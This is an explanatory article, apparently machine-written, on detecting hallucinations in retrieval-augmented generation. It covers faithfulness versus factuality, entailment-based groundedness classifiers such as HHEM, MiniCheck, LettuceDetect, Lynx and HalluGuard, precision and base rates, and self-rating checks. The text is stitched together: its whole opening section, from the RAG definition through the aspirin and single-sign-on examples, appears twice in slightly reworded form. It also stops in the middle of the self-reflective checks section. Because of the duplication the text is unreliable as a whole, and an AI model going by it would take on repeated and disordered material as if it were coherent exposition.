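# Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented generation: classifiers compared with self-reflective checks

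## What counts as a hallucination in an answer built on retrieved documents?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for making a large language model, a program trained to produce text, answer questions from a set of documents. A search component first picks out the passages closest to the user's question from a collection such as a company's manuals or a database of court decisions. The system adds these passages, the retrieved context, to the question in the model's input, and the model writes an answer from both. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describe this as an "open-book" setting, in contrast to the "closed-book" setting of a model that relies only on what it learned in training.

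Retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Magesh and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two companies that had advertised RAG as a cure for hallucination, on about 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without retrieved documents. Those rates are for 2024 systems, but errors still arise in the same ways.

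### How errors get past retrieval

The evidence for an answer can be missing from the model's input. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes cases where the search never finds the right passage from cases where it finds the passage but a later step drops it while assembling the input. Even current models score much lower when evidence is missing. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents, compares answers from the correct pages alone with answers from the top three retrieved pages. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 2 to 4 points lower with the retrieved pages when those included everything needed, and 35 to 39 points lower when a needed page was absent. Ideally, a model would decline to answer when it lacks the evidence, but Joren (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that the larger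 models of the time often gave a wrong answer instead.

A model can also misread evidence that it has. In the *VELD-QA* test, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 26 points even when it had every page it needed. In 87% of the errors made with all the needed pages present, the Gemini 2.5 models cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) removed the search step and gave models the correct passages from intelligence reports. The best model tested, the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B, still gave flawed answers to 28% of the factual questions and 70% of the risk-assessment questions.

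Retrieving more text only partly helps, because a longer input also contains more distracting material. In the systems-level analysis, answers were best with a moderate number of passages and got worse with more. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026), a method that recovered much of the missing evidence raised accuracy on multi-step questions only from 44.9% to 50.2%. Reasoning errors made up a larger share of the remaining failures, partly because fewer failures came from missing evidence.

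The model may also ignore the evidence and answer from its training. Sometimes the evidence itself is wrong or out of date, and a model that follows it closely will repeat the mistake.

### Faithful and factual

These last two cases show the difference between two properties that people easily confuse. An answer is faithful, or grounded, if the retrieved context supports it, and factual if it is true. Suppose the town library closes at 5 pm on Saturdays, and someone asks when it closes that day.

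| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The retrieved page gives 5 pm. The answer is "5 pm". | The retrieved page is last year's and gives 6 pm. The answer is "6 pm". |
| **Unfaithful** | The retrieved page is last year's and gives 6 pm. The answer is "5 pm", from the model's training. | The retrieved page gives 5 pm. The answer is "7 pm". |

The legal study includes a real example of the top right cell, faithful but false. LexisNexis's tool answered a question about abortion law with a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool linked to a real case, still in force, that described the *Casey* standard. A reader who followed the link would have found text that appeared to support the answer. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

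*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives an example for the bottom left cell, unfaithful but true. The question is about the side effects of aspirin, and the retrieved text covers stomach irritation, bleeding and kidney problems. The answer repeats all three and adds that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, which is correct but not in the text. The text supports three of the answer's four claims (statements that can each be checked separately), so the answer's faithfulness is 75%. A stricter convention, common in benchmarks, counts the whole answer as unfaithful if a single sentence lacks support.

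In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) note that a true but unsupported claim can be helpful because it adds background that the source left out. Commey objects that the user cannot verify such a claim from the documents, and that a model adding unsupported claims will also state falsehoods whenever its memory is wrong. In one of his examples, a software company's assistant tells a customer that the business plan includes single sign-on, though the retrieved list of features does not mention it. His objection seems to me decisive for private or fast-changing material, where the model's memory is of little use, but weaker for general knowledge.

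## What counts as a hallucination in an answer built on retrieved documents?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for making a large language model, a program trained to produce text, answer questions from a set of documents. A search component finds the passages closest to the user's question in a collection such as a company's manuals or a database of court decisions. The system adds these passages, called the retrieved context, to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes an answer from both. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) describe this as an "open-book" setting, in contrast to the "closed-book" setting of a model that has only what it learned in training.

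Retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them. Magesh and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two companies that had advertised RAG as a remedy for hallucination, on about 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without documents. Those rates are for 2024 systems, but the same kinds of error still occur.

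### How errors get past retrieval

The evidence for an answer can be missing from the model's input. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes cases where the search never finds the right passage from cases where the system drops the passage later, while assembling the input. Missing evidence greatly lowers scores even for current models. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents, compares answers from the correct pages alone with answers from the top three retrieved pages. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 2 to 4 points lower with the retrieved pages when those included everything needed, and 35 to 39 points lower when a needed page was absent. Ideally, a model would decline to answer when evidence is missing, but Joren (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that the larger models of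 the time often gave a wrong answer instead.

A model can also misread evidence it has. In the *VELD-QA* test, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 26 points even when every needed page was present. In 87% of such errors, the Gemini models cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) removed the search step and gave models the correct passages from intelligence reports. The best model tested, the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B, gave flawed answers to 28% of the plainly factual questions and 70% of those about risks.

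Retrieving more text only partly helps, because a longer input also contains more distracting material. In the systems-level analysis, answers were best with a moderate number of passages and got worse with more. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026), a method that recovered much of the missing evidence raised accuracy on multi-step questions only from 44.9% to 50.2%. Reasoning errors made up a larger share of the remaining failures, partly because failures from missing evidence fell, which would raise that share even if the number of reasoning errors stayed the same.

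Two other cases have less to do with search or reading. The model may ignore the evidence and answer from its training, or the evidence may be wrong or out of date, and a model that follows it closely will repeat the mistake.

### Faithful and factual

An answer is faithful, or grounded, if the retrieved context supports it. It is factual if it is true of the world. Suppose someone asks when the town library closes on Saturdays, and the correct answer is 5 pm.

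| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The retrieved page gives 5 pm. The answer is "5 pm". | The retrieved page is last year's and gives 6 pm. The answer is "6 pm". |
| Unfaithful | The retrieved page is last year's and gives 6 pm. The answer is "5 pm", from the model's training. | The retrieved page gives 5 pm. The answer is "7 pm". |

The legal study gives a real example of a faithful but false answer. LexisNexis's tool answered a question about abortion law with a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool linked to a real case that described the *Casey* standard and had not itself been overturned, so a reader who followed the link would have found text that seemed to support the answer. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

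*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives an example of an answer that is true but unfaithful to the retrieved text. The question is about the side effects of aspirin, and the text covers stomach irritation, bleeding and kidney problems. The answer repeats all three and adds that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, which is correct but appears nowhere in the text. Three of the answer's four claims (individually checkable statements) have support, so its faithfulness is 75%. A stricter convention, common in benchmarks, counts the whole answer as unfaithful if a single sentence lacks support.

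Opinions differ on how bad a true but unsupported claim is. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, note that such a claim can help by adding background that the source left out. Commey objects that the user cannot verify it from the documents, and that relying on the model's memory produces falsehoods whenever that memory is wrong. In one example, an assistant tells a customer that a business plan includes single sign-on, although the retrieved list of features does not mention it. The objection is strongest for private or fast-changing material, where the model's memory is of little use.

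Researchers also disagree about which cells of the table count as hallucinations. Ji and colleagues use the term for the bottom row, text that is unfaithful to its source. Magesh and colleagues include any answer that contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support it, which covers the whole right-hand column and part of the bottom left. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the word for wrong answers that the model gives without any sign of doubt. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

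For RAG, it is more practical to test whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved text, because the system already has that text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test of factuality needs an outside authority, which may be hard to find or itself in dispute. Under the faithfulness test, a hallucination is a claim that the retrieved text does not support, even if it is true.

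In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called TRIVIA+ and told annotators to mark a well-known falsehood as "Supported" if the article backed it. A detector could therefore score perfectly on TRIVIA+ and still miss every false answer that the article supports. Training or prompting a model to be more faithful to its documents has the same problem. According to *FaithfulRAG* (2025), earlier methods of this kind made models rely less on their own memory but also made them more likely to accept flawed documents uncritically.

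### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Many papers divide unfaithful claims further. In the definitions of Ji and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. If the library's page gives 5 pm, the answer "7 pm" is intrinsic. If the answer adds that parking is free and the page does not mention parking, that claim is extrinsic. Either kind of claim may be true or false. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the context dates Google's founding to 2001 and the answer gives the correct year, 1998. The answer is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the context.

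Papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. The TRIVIA+ paper follows the survey by Ji and colleagues. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025), which presents a detector for RAG systems, credits the same survey but assigns the terms differently. It calls a claim intrinsic if it conflicts with the model's internal knowledge, and extrinsic if it conflicts with, misrepresents or disregards the retrieved documents. The answer "7 pm" is thus intrinsic in the TRIVIA+ paper and extrinsic in *MetaRAG*. Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" in a third sense, to mean inconsistent with the training data. Anyone comparing detection rates for "extrinsic hallucinations" across papers therefore needs to check how each one defines the term. The phrases "contradicted by the context" and "absent from the context" are longer but less ambiguous.

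### Two families of check

A groundedness classifier is a model trained to label a claim, or a whole answer, as supported or unsupported by a given text. It compares the answer with the retrieved context and returns a label or a score. Because it checks the answer only against that context, it cannot detect that an answer is false when the context supports it.

The other family of methods uses the model that wrote the answer. In a self-reflective check, that model rates its own answer or verifies variants of it, such as the reworded and opposite versions used in MetaQA. A consistency check such as SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement as a sign of error. In their original form, these methods do not use retrieved documents. An answer that is true but unfaithful to the documents may well pass because the model gives it every time. Sok and colleagues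 note that a wrong answer can pass for the same reason.

An LLM judge, a general language model prompted rather than trained to rate answers, can act as a classifier or a self-check. Chen and colleagues used theirs as a classifier, giving it the article, the question and the answer, and asking whether the article supported every part of the answer. A judge is a self-check if it wrote the answer and rates it without seeing the passages. Some cases are mixed, such as a model that rereads its own answer with the passages in view, so a report of an LLM judge's performance needs to specify which model judged and what it could see.

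### How to measure a detector

Most detectors produce a score and flag an answer when the score crosses a threshold. A hypothetical detector, for example, might examine 1,000 answers, of which 200 contain a hallucination.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good answers | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flags, 80 of 800, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, 160 of 240, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73.

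A lower threshold would raise both recall and the false-alarm rate. AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calculating it normally requires the scores behind the table. But if a detector returns only yes or no, and ties count as half, AUROC is the average of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate, which here is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85.

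Precision depends on something that is not a property of the detector at all, namely how common hallucinations are among the answers it examines. If π stands for that share, the base rate, then

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

The next table keeps the invented detector as it is, with 80% recall and 10% false alarms, and changes only the base rate.

| Hallucinated answers per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
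|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 0.84 |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 0.43 |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 0.14 |

AUROC stays at 0.85 in every row. F1 falls along with precision, and it can make a useless detector look good when hallucinations are common. For example, if half of the answers contain hallucinations, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.67.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect of prevalence on precision in a different field. They ran one detector of economic announcements, which looked for sudden price moves, on three lists of candidate dates. Real announcements made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the lists, and precision was 100%, 91% and 18%, respectively. Someone who had tested the detector only on the first two lists would have expected a precision of about 95% on the third. Recall also varied, by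 their counts, from 90% on the first list to about two thirds on the others, so the assumption of a fixed recall is an approximation.

Base rates for language models vary at least as widely. *HalluScan* (2026), which uses "hallucination" for an incorrect answer, found rates from 2.5% on multiple-choice commonsense questions to 93% on a set of deliberately misleading ones, both for small models. Test sets for detectors tend to contain a high proportion of faulty answers. About 35% of the answers in TRIVIA+ are unfaithful, because Chen and colleagues selected questions on which a model's answer had little overlap with the reference answer. The same detector would have lower precision on a working system with a lower hallucination rate, even if its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

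When hallucinations are rare, a low false-alarm rate can matter more than high recall. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models as checkers of bibliographic references, a task that involves no retrieved passages but shows the same trade-off. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% and wrongly flagged 16%. If 2% of references are faulty, which the paper describes as a realistic rate for a conference, about 16% of Gemini's flags are correct, compared with about 10% of Claude's.

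## How does a classifier check an answer against the retrieved text?

A groundedness classifier relies on textual entailment, an older language-processing task in which a model decides whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In a RAG system, the premise is retrieved text and the hypothesis is a claim from the answer or the whole answer.

Entailment runs in one direction. In an example from Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, visiting Iowa implies having visited the United States, but not the reverse. Datasets for the task usually have three labels: the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Groundedness classifiers generally merge the last two into one label, "unsupported".

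### From claims to a verdict

The full procedure begins by splitting the answer into claims. The system pairs each claim with each retrieved passage, and an entailment model scores every pair, usually from 0 for no support to 1 for full support. Each claim keeps its best score, since one supporting passage is enough. The answer takes the score of its worst claim, since a single unsupported claim makes it unfaithful under the strict convention. If that score does not exceed a threshold, often 0.5, the system flags the answer. With M(D, c) for the support that passage D gives to claim c,

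answer score = min over claims c of (max over passages D of M(D, c)).

Suppose someone asks about visiting the town library at the weekend. The search returns a page of opening hours and a page of directions. The directions page mentions a car park but no price. The answer makes three claims. The scores in this example are invented.

| Claim | Opening hours page | Directions page | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
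| The library closes at 5 pm on Saturdays. | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| The library is closed on Sundays. | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Parking at the library is free. | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The system takes each claim's highest score across the passages. The lowest of these is 0.31, so it flags the answer. Averaging these scores over the claims would give 0.74, and the answer would pass. Averaging each claim's scores over the passages would be even worse, because the claim about Sundays would drop to 0.49 even though the opening hours page states it outright.

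Some tools, such as the RAG evaluation toolkit Ragas, report the share of supported claims, which is two out of three for the library answer. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) tested Ragas and counted an answer as hallucinated only if this share fell below 50%, so the library answer would have passed.

Taking the best and worst scores lets errors accumulate. If a classifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, an answer with ten supported claims has a 40% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Similarly, if an irrelevant passage has a 5% chance of seeming to support an unsupported claim, ten such passages give that claim a 40% chance of being accepted. Real errors tend to occur together, so these figures are probably too high, but false alarms still become more likely as answers get longer, and misses become more likely as passages are added.

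Splitting answers into very small claims also takes a lot of computation. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small classifier of this type, cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that break down into 26 to 41 facts. Checking each fact against five documents requires 130 to 205 comparisons.

The benefit of splitting sentences into individual facts is less clear. Over a whole benchmark, splitting changed GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered that of the best MiniCheck model by 1.4, while requiring two to four times as much computation. The paper therefore recommends checking whole sentences, though it notes that splitting helps to locate an error. In one example from the paper, a sentence states that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control but that experts disagree. It contains four facts, and the source contradicts one of them, since the expert quoted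 there accepts the excuse about weather. Checking each fact separately should expose that error.

A sentence checked alone can also lose its meaning. For example, "It is closed on Sundays" cannot be checked until someone replaces "it" with "the library". In tests for the MiniCheck paper, GPT-4 rewrote such sentences, altering between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but average accuracy did not improve. The paper suggests that a model can often guess the missing reference because retrieval has already matched the claim with a relevant document.

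### Where the training labels come from

The entailment model needs labelled examples to learn from. For RAG, the most widely used collection is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which contains 17,790 answers, one from each of six language models for each of 2,965 tasks. The tasks were 989 everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, 1,033 requests to describe a restaurant or nightlife venue from structured data and customer reviews, and 943 news articles to summarise. The errors arose naturally, because nobody told the models to make mistakes.

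Annotators then marked the exact words that the source did not support. They labelled each marked span as either a conflict or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. In one case, according to the source, 3D ultrasounds are best done between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The answer gave 20 to 32 weeks as the time for the best pictures, and the annotators marked that phrase as a conflict. Baseless information was much more common than conflicts, especially in answers to questions.

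Two people labelled every answer. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were hallucinated. A third review settled the larger differences. The disagreement over wording makes it hard to interpret small differences between detectors that mark the exact hallucinated words.

Some labels depend on conventions. Niu and colleagues counted statements that were absent from the source but possibly true as hallucinations, and tagged them so that other researchers could treat them differently. They also had to decide what an empty data field means. If a bar's Wi-Fi field is blank and the answer says the bar has no Wi-Fi, RAGTruth counts that as a hallucination.

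By these rules, 43% of the answers contain at least one hallucination. The rate is 69% for the business descriptions and 29% for the answers to questions. It also varies by model, from about 14% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 66% for Mistral-7B. The Llama 2 and Mistral models produced roughly 90% of the faulty answers, so a detector trained on RAGTruth learns mainly from the mistakes of outdated models. In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana (2025) says it is unclear whether trained detectors will work well when newer models make different kinds of errors.

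Because human annotation is slow, many developers generate faulty examples instead. Ravi and colleagues started from correct answers in existing question-answering datasets and had GPT-4o change each one slightly so that it no longer fitted the document. When people checked 200 original and altered answers, their agreement with the labels was 0.94.

MiniCheck instead altered the document. It split a claim into facts and had GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact, so that the fact followed only from both together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, which supported the claim, and further documents that each left one sentence out. Most of these did not support the claim. A model trained on these pairs cannot succeed by matching words, because the supporting and unsupporting documents are almost the same.

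HalluGuard, a classifier by Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, has a longer production line:

1. The developers sampled 250,000 English web documents and removed unsafe, low-quality, very short and repetitive ones, which left 86,024.
2. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each document in one of 18 styles, so that the training set would not consist only of web prose.
3. The same model wrote one claim for each document. Half of the claims had support, a quarter contradicted the document and a quarter added something absent from it.
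4. A large model, Qwen3-32B, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, each judged every claim and explained the judgement. The developers marked the large model's response as the better one.
5. They discarded every case in which the large model disagreed with the label that the claim was written to have. This left 83,020.
6. Two other large models compared each pair of responses without knowing which was marked as better. Only the 75,360 pairs for which both chose the large model's response went into training.

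To check the result, two human experts compared 100 of the pairs. They agreed on 75, and in 71 of those they preferred the large model's response.

When Qwen3-32B's answer differs from the label in the fifth step, the label may be wrong or the claim may be too subtle for the model. The filter removes the claim in either case, so the finished data contain few errors that Qwen3-32B could not already catch. Bergeron and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic claims may not capture the nuances of hallucinations in real systems.

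### Sentence-pair scorers

The simplest classifiers take two texts and return one number. Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) takes the retrieved context and normally the whole answer, so it skips the splitting and combining steps. Vectara trained the first version on entailment data and then on text pairs labeled for factual consistency. That version could process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) across both texts. The current open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has no fixed limit. It is small, with about 110 million parameters according to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*. It needs less than 600 MB of memory and takes about 1.5 seconds for 2,000 tokens on an ordinary processor.

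In Vectara's published examples, the hypothesis that the capital of France is Paris scores 0.01 when the premise says it is Berlin, even though the hypothesis is true. The inference from "I am in California" to being in the United States scores 0.65, and the reverse scores 0.13. Sardana describes HHEM scores as probabilities, so 0.8 means an 80% chance of consistency. That reading may not suit the open model's scores, since the inference from California to the United States is certain but scores only 0.65.

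A classifier that scores a whole answer at once can also miss an unsupported detail when the rest of the answer is supported. In an example from Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the source describes the plot of the film *Boyhood*, and the summary repeats the plot but adds the names of a director and two writers. The first HHEM gave this summary 0.98, close to full support, while HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26.

On RAGTruth, HHEM-2.1-Open caught 54% of the hallucinated answers to questions, with 67% precision, and 32% of the hallucinated summaries, with 76% precision. The low recall on summaries is partly due to the threshold. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* reports that the median score for hallucinated summaries was at least 0.64 at every length of source text tested, so more than half of them passed at a threshold of 0.5. Vectara's commercial successor, HHEM-2.3, caught at least 76% of the same hallucinated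 summaries and works in 11 languages, but its weights are not public.

MiniCheck scores each sentence of the answer against one document at a time and keeps that sentence's highest score. Its main version has 770 million parameters. The developers trained it on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an entailment dataset, then tested it on LLM-AggreFact, which they assembled from ten sets of human-labeled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate, so guessing scores 50%. MiniCheck reached 74.7% and GPT-4 75.3%. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

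*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) presents a newer model, HallDetect, which also checks an answer claim by claim but splits the source and combines the scores differently. It cuts the source into chunks of several sizes, so that either a short passage or a long one can support a claim. A high contradiction score for one claim is enough to flag the whole answer.

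### Token-level taggers

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) takes the context, question and answer as a single input and returns a probability of hallucination for each token of the answer. It joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into spans. An application can highlight these spans to show users which parts of the answer may be wrong, which is not possible with a single score for the whole answer.

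The model learned this from the spans marked in RAGTruth. In one example, the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, according to the source, but the answer has "highest 75%", so annotators marked those two words. During training, each answer token inside a marked span has the label 1 and every other answer token has the label 0. The model uses the context and question to make its predictions, but their tokens have no labels.

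LettuceDetect comes in two sizes, with 150 million and 396 million parameters, and processes 30 to 60 answers per second on one GPU. On RAGTruth, the larger model reached an F1 of 79.2% at detecting whether an answer contains a hallucination, but 58.9% at locating the hallucinated characters within it. Human annotators also agreed less often about which spans were hallucinated than about whether an answer contained a hallucination.

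The answer-level score varies widely by task, with an F1 of 88.5% for business descriptions and 59.7% for summaries. Part of the gap arises because hallucinations are more than twice as common in the business descriptions, and F1 rises with their frequency. But recall is also higher for business descriptions, at 87% against 56%, so the errors in summaries seem to be harder to find.

LettuceDetect has since gained versions for seven languages and some smaller models. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds taggers for further languages, including Danish and Icelandic. Because no human-marked corpus like RAGTruth was available, it used a language model to write hallucinated answers with a label for every token.

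### Models that reason before they label

Other developers train a general language model to explain its judgement before giving it. Lynx, developed by Ravi and colleagues at Patronus AI, is a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. It takes a question, a document and an answer, writes its reasoning as bullet points, and ends with PASS or FAIL. It was trained on only 2,400 examples, with reasoning written by GPT-4o.

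Ravi and colleagues tested Lynx on HaluBench, their own benchmark of 15,000 answers. The 70-billion-parameter version was almost one percentage point more accurate than GPT-4o on average, and 8.3 points more accurate on medical questions from research abstracts. In most parts of HaluBench, about half the answers are faithful. Nearly all the hallucinated answers are errors deliberately generated with a model, and four of the six parts used the same method that produced Lynx's training data.

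The part of HaluBench with naturally occurring errors comes from RAGTruth. According to the model card from Patronus AI, the 8-billion-parameter Lynx was right on 80.0% of these answers, the same as Llama 3 before the extra training. Only 160 of the 900 answers contain hallucinations, so a program that always returned PASS would be right 82% of the time. The training did help on questions that require reasoning over numbers in a passage, where it raised accuracy from 58.2% to 77.8%.

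A PASS or FAIL verdict also doesn't distinguish hallucinations from other faults. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used the larger Lynx model to screen 2,989 answers. Lynx caught nearly all the hallucinations, but its precision was only 36% to 57% because it also gave FAIL verdicts to incomplete answers and refusals. The project had GPT-5 sort the flagged answers and counted only contradictions and unsupported additions as hallucinations.

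Patronus AI later released Lynx 2.0, an 8-billion-parameter successor trained on longer financial and medical documents. It has since retired Lynx as a product, but the paper is still public.

HalluGuard is smaller, at 4 billion parameters. It takes one document and one claim, reasons about them, and returns a label with a justification that cites the document. Training on the pairs of responses described above pushed the model towards the better one in each pair. Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact was 75.7%, or 67.6% with reasoning switched off. On the RAGTruth part of that benchmark, reasoning added 21.8 points. Qwen3-4B, the general model from which HalluGuard was built, can also reason, and it scored 83.7% on RAGTruth against HalluGuard's 84.0%. On RAG answers, reasoning therefore improved accuracy far more than the special training did.

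Bergeron and colleagues also give HalluGuard's raw counts for RAGTruth, which show what balanced accuracy leaves out.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated claims | 984 | 282 | 1,266 |
| Supported claims | 1,396 | 13,649 | 15,045 |

On single claims, HalluGuard has a recall of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, much like the hypothetical detector in the previous section. But its precision is only 41%, so most of its flags are false alarms. This is because checking claim by claim lowers the base rate. Fewer than 8% of the claims are hallucinated, compared with 43% of whole answers in the same corpus.

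The next table collects the developers' own results for the main models.

| Model | Parameters | Output | Developers' own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | One score per pair of texts | F1 of 60.0% on RAGTruth questions and 44.8% on its summaries |
| LettuceDetect (large) | 396 million | One score per token | F1 of 79.2% on all RAGTruth answers |
| MiniCheck | 770 million | One score per sentence and document | Balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact |
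| HalluGuard | 4 billion | Reasoning, label and justification | Balanced accuracy of 75.7% on LLM-AggreFact |
| Lynx | 70 billion | Reasoning, then PASS or FAIL | Accuracy of about 87% on HaluBench |

These figures cannot be used to rank the systems. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does not directly compare its own detector with LettuceDetect and MiniCheck, because the systems differ in training data, test conditions and measures. Even the two results on LLM-AggreFact are not directly comparable, because HalluGuard's average includes RAGTruth, which was added to the benchmark after MiniCheck's paper. Over the original ten datasets, HalluGuard averages 74.9%, almost the same as MiniCheck.

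### Limits of the method

Taking the best score over passages assumes that one passage is enough to support a claim. Suppose one library page says that every branch with a café opens on Sundays, and another says that the Grove Street branch has a café. Together they support the claim that Grove Street opens on Sundays, but neither does so alone. Both scores will be low, so the system will flag a faithful claim.

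*MiniCheck* explicitly assumes that a single document contains all the evidence needed to check a claim. It suggests joining several documents into one input where necessary, but its test data never required evidence from separate documents, so its scores are little evidence of how well this works. LettuceDetect, Lynx and HHEM can take all the passages together, so they don't need this assumption. They still have to connect evidence across passages, and the text has to fit within their input limits.

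Input length was a serious constraint for early classifiers. RAGTruth examples average about 800 tokens and run to more than 2,600, while the first HHEM accepted at most 512. A system can cut a long document into pieces and score each one, but a cut may separate a figure from the heading that explains it, or a pronoun from the name it refers to. This is the same problem that arises with several passages, but within one document. HallDetect's mixture of chunk sizes is meant to reduce it. Newer models accept much longer inputs but may be less accurate on them. Vectara attributes HHEM-2.1-Open's weakness on long texts to its base model, which was originally trained mostly on short ones.

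Arithmetic causes a different difficulty because the correct answer may not appear in the text. One HaluBench passage reports an American football game in which the Chiefs kicked a 42-yard field goal and the Rams a 41-yard one. The question is which team kicked the longest field goal, and the answer under test is "Rams". The passage mentions the Rams repeatedly, so a classifier that matches words will find apparent support for that answer. To reject it, a classifier has to find both distances and compare them. It also needs the question, since "Rams" alone is not a claim. Sardana found that HHEM worked better with the question added to the premise.

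Sardana tested several detectors on questions of this type, counting any incorrect answer as a hallucination. HHEM and Prometheus, another model trained to grade answers, were of little use. Methods that used a general language model did better, both here and on financial questions that require calculation. This fits HalluGuard's large gain from reasoning, since a model that writes out intermediate steps can do the comparison before it gives a label, while a small entailment model outputs only a single score.

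The classifier takes the retrieved text as given, so reasoning about a passage does not help if the passage is false. Under the definition Ravi and colleagues use for Lynx, an incorrect answer counts as faithful if it agrees with the context, even when the context is irrelevant to the question. They chose this rule because a user's own documents may legitimately conflict with outside sources.

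## How can a model check its own answer?

A groundedness classifier compares an answer with a text. Self-reflective checks use evidence from the model that wrote the answer: its assessment of the answer, other answers it gives to the same question, or the numbers it computes while writing. Researchers designed most of these checks for models that answer from memory, and the scores mean something different when the model is given retrieved passages.

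### Self-rating

The simplest check is to ask the model a second question after it has answered. This can be how confident it is in the answer, from 0% to 100%, or whether the answer is true.

A more elaborate version, called P(True), uses the model's probabilities instead of its words. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had a model produce several answers to a question, then showed it the whole list, repeated the most probable answer and asked whether that answer was (a) true or (b) false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "a". The prompt also contained up to 20 solved examples. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698 at separating right answers from wrong ones. It did better with larger models, and the largest tested was a 70-billion-parameter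 Llama 2, so the figure may understate what current models can do.

Stated percentages raise a further question, which is whether they match the real rate of success. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

calibration error = Σ over bins of (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

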